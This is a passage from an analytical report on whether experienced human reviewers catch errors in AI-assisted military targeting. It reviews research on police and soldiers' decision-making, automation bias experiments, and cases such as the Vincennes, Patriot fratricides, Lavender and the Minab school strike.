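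The distinction between training and length of service also appears in eye-tracking research on police officers. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force* (Li and Cui, 2026) reviews 15 such experiments. In one, 72% of the officers who scanned a dangerous scene efficiently had tactical training, compared with 53% of the rest, but the two groups had served for similar lengths of time. In another, 13 novices and 11 elite officers faced a man who pulled out a phone. Novices wrongly shot him in 61.5% of these scenarios and elite officers in 18.2%. The elite officers kept their eyes on his hand, while the novices tended to glance down at their own gun. The samples are small, and people who join elite units differ from novices in more than training.

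These officers have learned to find threats. Li and Cui report that tactical officers watch a suspect's hands and hips and spend much less time looking at his face than patrol officers do. That is a sensible way to find a gun, but they may miss signs that he is terrified or trying to surrender. *Oscillatory Neural Correlates of Police Firearms Decision-Making in Virtual Reality* likewise attributes the speed of British firearms officers to their greater orientation towards threat. An operator who is supposed to find reasons to spare someone needs to have learned to look for different things.

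Distance does protect an analyst in an office from the errors people make when they are being shot at. In an experiment that Li and Cui describe, 36 officers took part in shooting scenarios with and without a cannon that fired plastic pellets at them. They wrongly shot unarmed suspects 18.3% of the time with the cannon and 11.8% without it. They looked in much the same places either way, but their wrongful shots came about 80 milliseconds sooner than their justified ones, as if they had fired at what they expected to see. In a follow-up, three weeks of practice did not remove the effect. Distance also has a drawback, since the analyst cannot look inside the car as the soldier could.

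Newer trials show how hard it is to measure improvement in restraint. Olma, Sutter and Sülzenbrück (2024), in *Blended police firearms training improves performance in shoot/don't shoot scenarios*, randomly assigned 52 police cadets to practise either where to look or how to shoot straight. Those who practised where to look became quicker at responding and at hitting an armed attacker. But nobody in either group wrongly shot anyone, even before the training, so the trial could not show whether the training reduces wrongful shootings. Improvements in a laboratory may also not carry over to police work. *Disrupting the Effects of Implicit Bias* reports that training against unconscious prejudice has had, at best, no effect on racial disparities in officers' actions in the field.

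### Learning the rules and whom they protect

Teaching soldiers the rules seems to work, at least by their own account. Warner and colleagues, whose study of ethics training in Iraq showed a drop in needless damage to property, also asked soldiers whether they had faced an ethical situation in which they did not know how to respond. Before the training 30% said yes, and afterwards 11% did. The share who said their training had made clear how to behave towards non-combatants rose from 74% to 97%. The researchers picked soldiers at random within their companies, and 84% of those invited after the training took part, so the change is unlikely to be due to only the most enthusiastic soldiers responding. But a soldier can know a rule and still think it shouldn't apply when his friends are in danger.

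*Can IHL training influence military conduct in war* (Bell, 2024) surveyed 1,126 trainee officers at the start or end of one of three US Army courses: four years at the military academy at West Point, part-time training at a civilian university, or three months at officer candidate school. One question was whether they would risk their own unit's safety to limit civilian deaths. New trainees on all three courses were undecided or put their own troops first. By the end, West Point cadets had moved towards protecting civilians even at a risk to their unit, while trainees on the two less intensive courses had barely moved. Civilian students showed no change over their time at university, so growing older does not explain the cadets' shift.

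The less intensive courses did make trainees more protective of civilians when the alternative was achieving a military objective rather than keeping their comrades safe. This is mildly encouraging for people who review strikes from a distance, since their friends are seldom in the line of fire. But a commander can easily make reviewers weigh civilians against their own side's safety again by telling them who will be hit by rockets tomorrow if they don't approve the strike.

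Bell compared different people at the start and end of training, so cadets who dropped out of West Point could account for some of the change. Final-year cadets also know which answer their instructors would like. These results are about schooling, and most trainees have not been to war, so any improvement in their views came before the experience that is supposed to produce good judgement.

Bell also surveyed army veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan about their leaders. They reported that West Point graduates enforced the law of war more than other officers did, but were no stricter about rules in general. The graduates also seemed to put more emphasis on ethics and on protecting civilians, though those differences could be due to chance. Units whose leaders told them that protecting civilians was the right thing to do gave it much higher priority, even after Bell allowed for discipline, enemy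 threat, time under fire and several other influences. However, each veteran described both the leader and the unit, so one who admired his lieutenant may have been generous about both.

The International Committee of the Red Cross has studied how such norms take hold, most prominently in *The Roots of Restraint in War* (2018). Bell's *What Are the Roots of Restraint?*, for which he surveyed soldiers in the Philippines and Australia, concludes that a mixture of legal briefings, discussion, case studies and field exercises works best. It also finds that an army's own values matter, as does comradeship, which Australian soldiers call "mateship". A soldier may hold fire because his mates would despise him for shooting a child, but in a worse unit the same loyalty may keep him quiet when one of them shoots a child.

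### Saying no

Researchers know least about the willingness to refuse, although a human check is of little use without it. Most of the evidence is soldiers' predictions of their own behaviour. Warner and colleagues found that training made soldiers more likely to say they would report a comrade. But the share who said they had actually stopped a comrade from mistreating a non-combatant was 5.0% before the training and 2.9% afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance.

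The apparent decline in soldiers stopping mistreatment may hide an improvement, because there was less mistreatment to stop. Before the training, 34 soldiers had witnessed some and 20 had stopped some. Afterwards, 12 had witnessed some and the same number had stopped some. If everyone who stepped in was also a witness, the share of witnesses who acted rose from 59% to 100%. But twelve people is a small sample, and stopping a comrade from kicking a prisoner is easier than refusing a commander's order to strike. The share of soldiers who said that members of their unit ignored the rules of engagement stayed at about 3%.

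Some training may even make refusal harder. In *Soldiers' Dilemma*, Joyce (2022) ran a survey experiment with soldiers in Liberia, where American instructors had taught both respect for human rights and obedience to civilian authorities. When the two conflicted, the soldiers tended to put loyalty to their unit, the military and its shared goals first, and those with the most American training did so most strongly. These soldiers may have differed from their colleagues in other ways, but the result makes sense because armies spend much of their training teaching people to depend on one another. An operator who blocks the strike on the van has to disappoint both her commander and the troops under rocket fire.

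It is also not clear that long service is what makes people refuse to go along with wrongful killing. The pilot Hugh Thompson was 24 when he landed his helicopter between American soldiers and villagers at My Lai.

### What combat teaches

Combat may be the wrong kind of experience for making lethal moral decisions. In the brigade that Warner and colleagues studied, soldiers reported how often they had experienced events such as ambushes, sniper fire and the death of someone they knew, which gave each soldier a combat score from 0 to 45. Each extra point raised the odds of having mistreated a non-combatant or destroyed property needlessly by 7%. Soldiers who spent more than 20 hours a week outside the base averaged 19 points and the others averaged 8, a difference large enough to roughly double the odds. Age, rank and earlier deployments made no clear difference once the researchers accounted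 for combat. However, only 28 soldiers admitted to such conduct, so the study could have missed a modest benefit from earlier deployments.

Time at war seems to have a similar effect. In the larger army survey that supplied the researchers' earlier sample, soldiers who had been in Iraq longer behaved worse and were less willing to report a comrade. This strengthens the case for the training, because without it we would expect the brigade's conduct to get worse over the following months. It also counts against the idea that soldiers become more scrupulous simply by staying longer.

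Anger and grief explain some of this, as the 2006 army survey suggested. But combat could distort judgement even in a soldier who never lost his temper, because he quickly sees the results of firing too late but may never see the results of firing too early. If he fires too late, he may die or watch a friend die. If he fires too early at a figure in a window and the patrol moves on, he may never learn that it was a woman hanging out washing. He therefore learns to fire sooner, and his reactions may become excellent by the standard of keeping the patrol alive.

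Unit culture can reinforce the habit of shooting first. If everyone in a platoon has learned it, even newcomers who have never been ambushed will pick it up from people they admire. Bell warns of "ethical breakdown" among soldiers under the strain of combat.

This bears on whether a sergeant with three infantry tours or an analyst with two thousand hours on the software should review the file on the van. Neither record is proof of good judgement. The sergeant has seen rocket crews up close and may notice at once that the driver doesn't behave like a member of one. But he may also have learned to decide quickly in places where his friends died because someone hesitated. The analyst has no such habit to unlearn. But if nobody has told her which of her approvals were wrong, she may have learned little beyond how to use the software.

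### How to find out

None of these researchers compared experienced and inexperienced people on real decisions about whom to strike. To do so, researchers would need several hundred files from past strikes, including some where investigators later visited the site and established who died. They would give the same files to new recruits, infantry veterans and analysts with long practice on the system. They would record separately whether each reviewer noticed the crucial detail, knew which rule it affected, and still refused after a senior officer pressed for approval. They would also have to retest the same people as they gained experience, because differences between the groups might only reflect who had left the job. Experienced reviewers might look better if people with poor judgement had left, or worse if the most thoughtful people had left.

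Recruiting enough participants would not be the main obstacle. Suppose novices approve 30% of wrongful strikes and veterans 20%. About 290 judgements of wrongful strikes from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Fifteen reviewers per group could supply these by each judging 20 files on wrongful strikes, though researchers would want more reviewers because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

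Establishing the right answers would be much harder. Forces mostly investigate strikes that somebody has complained about, and these may differ from the rest. To get a fair sample, researchers would have to send investigators to randomly chosen strike sites, many of them in enemy territory. Even when the facts are known, people may disagree about whether a strike was proportionate. Researchers could keep only the cases on which a panel of lawyers and officers agreed, but that would remove the hardest ones, where people most want an experienced judge.

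Researchers also could not send people to war at random to see how it affected them. The closest substitute would be to study units in which a duty roster, rather than anyone's choice, determined who saw combat and who stayed on base. Willingness to refuse a strike is hard to test too, because refusing has no real consequences in an exercise. Researchers would have to deceive reviewers into believing that the strike and the commander's displeasure were real, while ensuring that an approval did not launch a missile.

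Armed forces hold the strike records and may not want outsiders to count the mistakes. But they could start on part of this themselves by investigating a random sample of strikes and telling each reviewer what the investigators found. Even before there were enough results to analyse, reviewers would learn how their decisions turned out, as fire commanders do when they see how a fire responds.

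## Experiments on whether human reviewers correct a machine's errors

Suppose, to take invented figures, that a targeting program recommends 100 strikes a day and 10% of them are wrong. Reviewers catch 60% of the mistakes, so four wrong strikes go ahead. The force then buys faster software, which recommends 1,000 strikes a day with the same error rate. The reviewers now have less time for each file and catch only 30% of the mistakes, so 70 wrong strikes go ahead. In general,

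wrong strikes = *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*),

where *N* is the number of recommendations, *e* is the share that are wrong, and *c* is the share of those errors that reviewers catch. Ten times as many recommendations led to 17.5 times as many wrong strikes, because *c* halved.

Experience can raise *c* only if the reviewer has information that would reveal the error. If the software flags a building because an old record lists it as a barracks, and the reviewer checks the building against the same record, she will agree with the software. In such cases *c* is close to zero however long she has served. This kind of failure is one possible explanation for the strike on the school in Minab.

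Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and block justified strikes. If 900 of a system's 1,000 recommendations are sound, reviewers who refuse one in ten of the sound ones would lose the force 90 legitimate targets. An experiment has to measure both kinds of mistake, because a reviewer could catch every bad recommendation by refusing everything. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice, leads reviewers to miss more of its errors, while algorithm aversion, the rejection of a machine's correct advice, leads them to block more justified strikes.

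Algorithm aversion can also kill people when the machine correctly advises holding fire. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification. The Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 made the opposite mistake. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) notes that those crews followed the system's classification although they had seen that some of its displays were wrong.

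Outsiders cannot measure *c* for real strikes without the armed forces' records, so researchers have used simpler tasks in which they know the right answer.

### Friendly or enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in 2022, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the wings and tail of a pictured aircraft whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds, they then received advice from a supposed teammate, either an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as extensively tested in some rounds and still in testing in others, and they randomized whether the advice was right.

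Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer about 20% of the time, those with a moderate amount 25%, and those with the most 16%. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. People who had failed all five practice rounds changed their answer on the AI's advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect practice score.

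Changing an answer is not in itself a sign of bias. The average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The results therefore show more clearly who follows a machine's advice than who follows it too much, though there is some evidence on the latter. Among people with low practice scores, about half of the changes made by those who knew least about AI corrected a wrong answer, compared with nearly 70% of the changes made by those who knew most.

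In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. Their main results come from the easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough for a careful viewer to work out the answer.

| What participants did | Out of which rounds | Cadets | Public |
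|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | All easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer (adjusted estimate) | Only those in which the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after the AI gave the right answer | All easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The 3.9% is 20 rounds out of 516, and the 9.0% is 143 out of 1,592. Both totals include rounds in which the AI was right, so there was no wrong advice to follow. Excluding those rounds roughly doubles the percentages. The adjusted estimates also account for differences in age, sex, practice score, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. For the cadets, the true figure could plausibly be from 4.4% to 12.1%.

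Kahn and colleagues call the last row algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time. But they seem to have counted everyone who kept their answer after correct advice, including people who had been right from the start and agreed with the AI. A rough calculation can estimate how often cadets rejected advice they needed. If the AI was right in half of the 516 rounds, cadets kept their answer in 229 of about 258. In the practice rounds they had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly. At that rate, they would already have been right in about 199 of the 258 rounds. That leaves about 30 rounds in which a cadet kept a wrong answer and 29 in which a cadet accepted the correction. Cadets may thus have rejected correct advice about half the time when they needed it, or more often if the time limit made their first answers worse.

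The 8.3% also doesn't count cadets who made the same mistake as the AI, because they had no right answer to abandon. Suppose the AI is wrong 100 times. Going by the practice scores, cadets would start with the right answer 77 times and abandon it about eight times, so they would catch about 69% of the errors. The public, who got 52% of the practice pictures right, would start with the right answer 52 times and abandon it 18 times, so they would catch only about 34%. Most of the cadets' advantage would then come from being better at recognising aircraft, and less from keeping a right answer when the AI disagreed.

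Kahn and colleagues think that West Point's military and AI training probably explains the cadets' results, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Their analysis gives little support to the role of AI training, since knowledge of AI made no detectable difference to who followed wrong advice. The groups also differed in other ways. The cadets had volunteered through a single course, and 59% were studying science or engineering, compared with 36% of the public sample. In the three years between the two surveys, chatbots became part of everyday life, and many people saw one confidently give a wrong answer.

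The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still in testing, while the public responded almost the same way to both. Relying more on a tested adviser is sensible, although it did not help here because the researchers had set the advice at random. In an army, it would make reviewers dependent on whoever certifies the software. If the certificate overstates the software's reliability, the reviewers who pay most attention to it will be misled the most.

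These cadets were about 22 years old and had military training, but almost none of the experience that supporters of human review have in mind. The task also tested perception rather than moral judgement, since nobody had to decide whether to shoot the aircraft down. In the example of the rocket courier, the equivalent task is checking whether this is the right van, which an operator could do perfectly without considering the boy in the passenger seat.

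### A robot that gave random advice

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) put 135 people in charge of simulated drone strikes and reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight pictures of possible destinations for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with the answer. The participant then answered again and chose whether to launch a missile.

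The robot told participants at the start that it could make mistakes and stressed that the decision was theirs. Its advice was random. Even so, when it disagreed with them, participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time and their decision about whether to fire 61.9% of the time. When it agreed, they almost never changed their minds. Their first answers were right in 72.1% of rounds, but after the robot disagreed, they were right only 53.8% of the time.

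We can estimate *c* from these figures. Out of every 100 wrong recommendations, participants would have started with the right answer in about 72. The fall in accuracy implies that they gave up a right answer slightly more than half the time when the robot contradicted it, which leaves about 34 right answers. In the other 28 cases, they had already made the same mistake as the robot and kept their answer when it agreed. They therefore caught about a third of the robot's errors, compared with the 72% they would have caught by ignoring it.

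The participants had some sense of when they might be mistaken. They were more likely to change a wrong identification than a right one, and those who changed theirs had initially been less confident in it (49 on a scale of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs). Participants who had first identified civilians were also less likely to change their minds than those who had first identified enemies. People were therefore harder to persuade to strike than to hold back, which is encouraging for human oversight of lethal decisions.

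It was also fairly reasonable for participants to listen to the robot. They were unsure what they had seen, believed the robot could process images, and had no reason to suspect it was guessing. If it had been right 90% of the time, deferring to it would have been wise. But the researchers never told them how their earlier decisions had turned out. Analysts who approve strikes and never learn who died are in the same position, and they too could go on trusting worthless advice for a long time.

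Making the robot less lifelike would probably not help much. The half of participants who faced a life-size machine deferred to it as much as the half who saw one projected on a screen. In a second experiment with virtual robots, Holbrook and colleagues found that participants trusted the most humanlike version slightly more than the least humanlike one, but they reversed most of their decisions when any version disagreed.

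This experiment mainly tested memory under time pressure, and the researchers did not intend it as a model of how armed forces identify targets. A real reviewer can usually replay the video, so the results apply best to reviewers who cannot look again or have too many files to do so.

### When the machine is more accurate than the reviewer

If a machine's advice is random, a reviewer does best to ignore it. Her task is harder if the machine is right more often than she is, because she then needs to know when to overrule it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reviewed experiments on human–AI teams in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. This standard is demanding, because a team can do better than the person alone and still do worse than the machine alone.

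The best evidence on why this happens in professional work comes from radiology. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues hired 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from past patients. Each radiologist read some X-rays with no other information, some with an AI's estimate of the probability of disease, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had. The researchers compared each reading with the combined opinion of five senior specialists.

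The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its estimates, they moved their own about 18% closer to them, but did not become more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, however, brought their estimates 4% closer to the specialists' opinion. This improvement was small, but it came from information the AI did not have, much as the weapons officer over Serbia could see a church that his operations centre had missed.

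On average, gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. Seeing the AI's estimate helped when the AI was confident that a patient did not have the disease, and when the radiologist had been unsure. It did harm when the AI was uncertain, and when the radiologist had been confident, often correctly, that nothing was wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues trace the losses to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. The second mistake is easy to make with a drone video too. Suppose an analyst starts with no view either way and concludes from the video that the van's driver is 70% likely to be a rocket courier, and software analysing the same video also gives 70%. If the two judgements were independent, she could multiply their odds, each about 2.3 to 1, to get about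 5.4 to 1, or 84%. But if both rest on the same blurred figure carrying a box, the probability is still 70%. With the 80% threshold from the earlier example, this mistake would turn a refusal into an approval.

The radiologists had received training on the AI, including 50 example cases with its estimates, and few considered it inaccurate. They had trouble combining two sources of evidence, which a general warning to be careful with AI would not fix. Agarwal and colleagues therefore conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without it.

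In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky developed a method for deciding which cases to automate. They tested it on members of the public who checked whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Let *x* be the AI's estimate of the probability that a statement is true, and suppose the estimates are calibrated, so that 80% of the statements it rates at 80% are true. Anyone who follows the AI will then be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. Let *V*(*x*) be the share of statements rated at *x* that people classify correctly when they see *x* and decide for themselves. Automating every case where *V*(*x*) is lower than the larger of *x* and 1 − *x*, and leaving the rest to people, gives the most right answers.

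The first 1,501 participants supplied the values of *V*. When the AI estimated an 81% chance that a statement was true, people were right about 79% of the time, so they would have done slightly better by following it. When the estimate was 57%, they were right about 64% of the time, more often than the AI. In general, people were more accurate than the AI when its estimate was near 50%, and less accurate when it was below 33% or above 69%. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the estimate was 100% than when it was 50%.

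The researchers then tried several arrangements on 2,000 new participants. People who decided every case were right 68.9% of the time without AI and 72.3% of the time with the AI's estimates. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest, accuracy rose to 74.7%, or 74.9% if people also saw the AI's estimates. Dividing the cases this way therefore produced almost all of the benefit, and having people and the AI work on the same case added very little.

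The AI in that experiment was OpenAI's GPT-4o. Without recruiting new participants, Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026 that could search the web.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides every case | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People see the AI's estimate and decide every case | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division of cases between AI and people | 75.7% | 86.7% |
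| Share of cases that go to people under the best division | 45.5% | 13.9% |

People who decided every case made the results slightly better with the older model, but would make them worse by more than three percentage points with the newer one. This figure assumes that people would respond to an estimate of, say, 90% in the same way whichever model gave it. If they trusted a famous new model more, they would overrule it less and worsen the results less.

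An army could not simply copy the best division of work. Fact-checkers lose little by mistaking a true statement for a false one, but killing a baker is much worse than letting one courier through. Automating the high-confidence cases would also let software kill without human approval. In a more cautious version, software would only discard the vans it classified as innocent with high confidence, and people would judge the rest. This would save reviewers' time without letting software alone decide to kill anyone, though it would miss some couriers.

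The method also depends on calibrated estimates and a known right answer for each case. A force that seldom finds out whom it has killed cannot check whether 90% of the drivers its software rates as 90% likely to be couriers are in fact couriers. Even with perfect calibration, the method measures only how often people and machines classify correctly. Davidovic and Sparrow would want a person's judgement behind the killing even if that made the classifications slightly less accurate.

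### Whether experts resist bad advice better

Experience did not reliably protect pilots from a bad recommendation in a simulated engine fire that Mosier and colleagues ran in 1992. An automated checklist wrongly told them to shut down the engine that was not burning. Jovchevski and colleagues report that 75% of the pilots complied, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist. With a traditional checklist, only 25% made the same error.

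That was an error of commission, in which somebody acts on wrong advice. In an error of omission, somebody fails to act because the machine gave no warning, as when a pilot doesn't notice the aircraft drifting off its altitude because no alarm has sounded. In a later study, Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones. Perhaps they had flown with reliable alarms for so long that they assumed nothing was wrong unless an alarm sounded. A targeting officer could come to rely in the same way on software that had always flagged nearby schools, and miss a school that it failed to flag. The aircraft and drone experiments could not detect this kind of error, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

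Experience seems to help radiologists somewhat in avoiding errors of commission, in which they follow a machine's wrong advice. In a 2023 study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues also describe, wrong advice from an AI made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate, but the least experienced were the most likely to follow it.

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, interpret the wider research more hopefully. Nine of the studies they reviewed found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine tested online workers, who are paid by the task and have reason to hurry, on problems such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others tested specialists on work unrelated to their jobs. The evidence of bias was much weaker when specialists did tasks that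 matched their real work, as they did in all four studies that found no bias. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that many participants followed the machine because they had no incentive to check it.

If they are right, experiments with students and online volunteers exaggerate how easily a trained analyst would give in. But thirteen studies are few, and those that found no bias may have been too small to detect it. The pilots in the engine-fire simulation are also a clear exception, since most of them followed the bad advice even though dealing with an engine fire is part of their job. They were under time pressure, and the checklist gave exact instructions. Jovchevski and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people over-rely on a machine more when it recommends a specific action than when it only helps them analyse the situation. A screen that displays "strike" may therefore mislead an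 officer more than one that marks where the van has stopped.

Experts may also err in the other direction, by relying too little on the machine. Both the radiologists and the fact-checkers underused the AI's estimates, but apparently for different reasons. The radiologists judged their own accuracy about correctly but gave the AI too little weight, whereas the fact-checkers gave the AI roughly the right weight but were overconfident in their own judgment. For example, 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice. If experienced targeting officers are like the radiologists, they will catch some errors that a novice would let through, but also reject sound recommendations that a novice would accept.

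One possible remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely on AI more when its recommendation comes first, and use it more appropriately when they have already formed a view. However, participants in the aircraft and drone experiments all gave their own answer first, and many still abandoned a correct one. Forming a view beforehand probably helps only if the reviewer has good evidence for it. A reviewer who has watched the van for an hour has more reason to stand by her view than someone who saw a picture for less than a second.

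It also matters why the reviewer gives in. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which people do not look at contrary evidence within reach, from strong automation bias, in which they see the evidence and follow the machine anyway. An officer who approves a strike without opening the drone video shows the weak form, which a rule requiring her to watch it could correct. If she watches the video, sees a family loading bread into the van, and still approves the strike because the software gave the van a score of 92, she shows the strong form, and the rule will not help. She would need to know how often the software is wrong about such vans. Jovchevski and colleagues exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload from both categories, so they would not call a reviewer biased if the force gave her only 72 seconds for each file.

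More accurate software could lead to more wrong strikes. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Reviewers who hardly ever see a mistake stop looking for one, so *c* may fall as *e* does. If 10% of the invented force's 1,000 daily recommendations are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of those, 40 wrong strikes go ahead each day. If an upgrade then halves the error rate to 5%, but the reviewers relax and catch only 10% of the errors, 45 wrong strikes go ahead.

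A large enough improvement would outweigh any loss of vigilance. An upgrade is certain to reduce wrong strikes only if the new error rate is below the old *e* × (1 − *c*), which here is 4%. If the error rate fell to 3%, there could be at most 30 wrong strikes, even if the reviewers caught nothing. If they did catch nothing, the force would still see its total fall from 40 to 30 and might credit the reviewers.

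## What the record of recent wars shows

The errors that become public in war are mostly ones that nobody caught, so they don't show how often people catch errors in a machine's advice. Experimenters can measure that by planting errors and counting the ones people catch. The public errors can still help to explain why people approved a wrongful attack, and to judge whether someone more experienced in the same position would have refused.

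### Opposite mistakes with similar machines

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its Aegis combat system had identified correctly. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft that their system had misidentified, killing three people. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares these cases because the equipment was similar. The Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot both track aircraft by radar and classify them by position, speed, electronic emissions and their reply to an automatic friend-or-foe signal. Both can fire automatically if the crew selects that mode. But the Navy trained its crews to make the decisions themselves, while the Army's crews learned to rely on the system.

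Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the Patriot's default because an incoming ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Operators trained largely through rote drills, and the system had come out of the 1991 Gulf War with an excellent reputation. In some of the 2003 incidents, the Patriot fired only after a person gave the required confirmation of the target. Kahn and colleagues quote a researcher who concluded that such a system, in the hands of badly trained staff, "is de facto a fully automated system".

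The crew of the Vincennes were fighting Iranian boats when the airliner took off. Intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier. The ship's Aegis system showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending and shot the airliner down, killing nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the sailors did not seem to recognise what the system was showing them. If so, it is wrong to say, as people often do, that they overrode it. Their mistake looks more like scenario fulfilment, as Arkin suggests, in which people interpret new information to fit what they already expect.

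The captain of the Vincennes, Will Rogers, had been a naval officer for more than twenty years, so inexperience is a poor explanation for his decision to fire. David Carlson, who commanded the frigate USS Sides nearby, judged the same aircraft to be no threat, so another officer in Rogers's place might have held fire. But Carlson was not in a gunfight at the time, and we cannot tell how he would have judged the aircraft if he had been.

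Longer service could even have done harm among Patriot operators. An operator with ten more years in the job would have had ten more years of the same drills, and perhaps more trust in the system after serving in the 1991 Gulf War. Practice with the system's typical misclassifications would have been more useful, and a newcomer could have had that too. Navy training also carried risks. A 1991 manual, written three years after the Navy shot down an Iranian airliner, taught crews that friend-or-foe equipment might be faulty, and that if time was short and no correct reply came, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". An officer who had learned this well would be quicker to fire on an airliner with a broken transponder.

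### Lavender and the limits that commanders set

The best-known account of human review as a formality comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a program that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The officers said reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man, even though they knew the program was wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli military replied that Lavender was only a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The Brennan Center also cites media investigations that found Israeli forces did not sufficiently corroborate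 targets recommended by AI.

Limits that commanders chose probably explain more of the deaths than the 20 seconds, which attracted the most attention. One limit was the score at which a man counted as a militant. An officer told +972 that the number of targets kept changing as the army changed that score, and that a broader definition of a militant brought in police officers and civil defence workers. The other was the number of bystanders a strike was allowed to kill. The officers said that the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior fighter and often bombed such men at home.

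In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an Israeli military order issued on October 7, 2023 had let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that each endangered up to 20 civilians, a far higher limit than in Israel's earlier wars. The order applied whether or not software had suggested the target. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said it had followed the law.

An invented example illustrates how many deaths better reviewers could have prevented under these rules. Suppose the army bombs 100 men at home, ten of whom the program has wrongly marked as militants, and each strike also kills five bystanders. The strikes kill 510 civilians, made up of 500 bystanders and the ten men. Perfect reviewers would catch all ten errors and save 60 people, the ten men and the 50 bystanders near them, or about 12% of the total. The other 450 would still die in strikes on correctly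 identified targets, which the rules allowed.

A more experienced reviewer might have caught more of the wrongly marked men if she had taken longer than 20 seconds. She could not have done much about the bystanders, because her orders allowed a strike expected to kill fifteen neighbours. People with far more experience than the reviewers had set that limit, and it had risen a long way since 2003. That year Sharon chose a smaller missile to spare civilians, although the leaders of Hamas were all in one building. Twenty years later, if the officers' account is right, the Israeli army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior member.

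The evidence on Lavender is thin. The officers who described it were anonymous, and outsiders cannot check how long reviews took. The 10% error rate came from a manual check of several hundred cases, which tested whether each man belonged to Hamas but not whether he was a lawful target.

### How a school stayed on a target list

The American missile strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab on February 28, 2026, was the deadliest reported in the war with Iran, according to Frankel's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026).

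There is still no final count of the dead. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) puts the toll at more than 150, about 120 of them children. Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) gives an independent count of 157, including 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* gives a figure of over 170, and Turse's early *Pentagon Report* (2026) gives at least 175.

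The UN mission concluded that the missile was aimed at the school building, not at the Revolutionary Guard compound next door. It also found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings. But Turse had already reported in March that a US "targeting error" led to the strike. Shalev writes that Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

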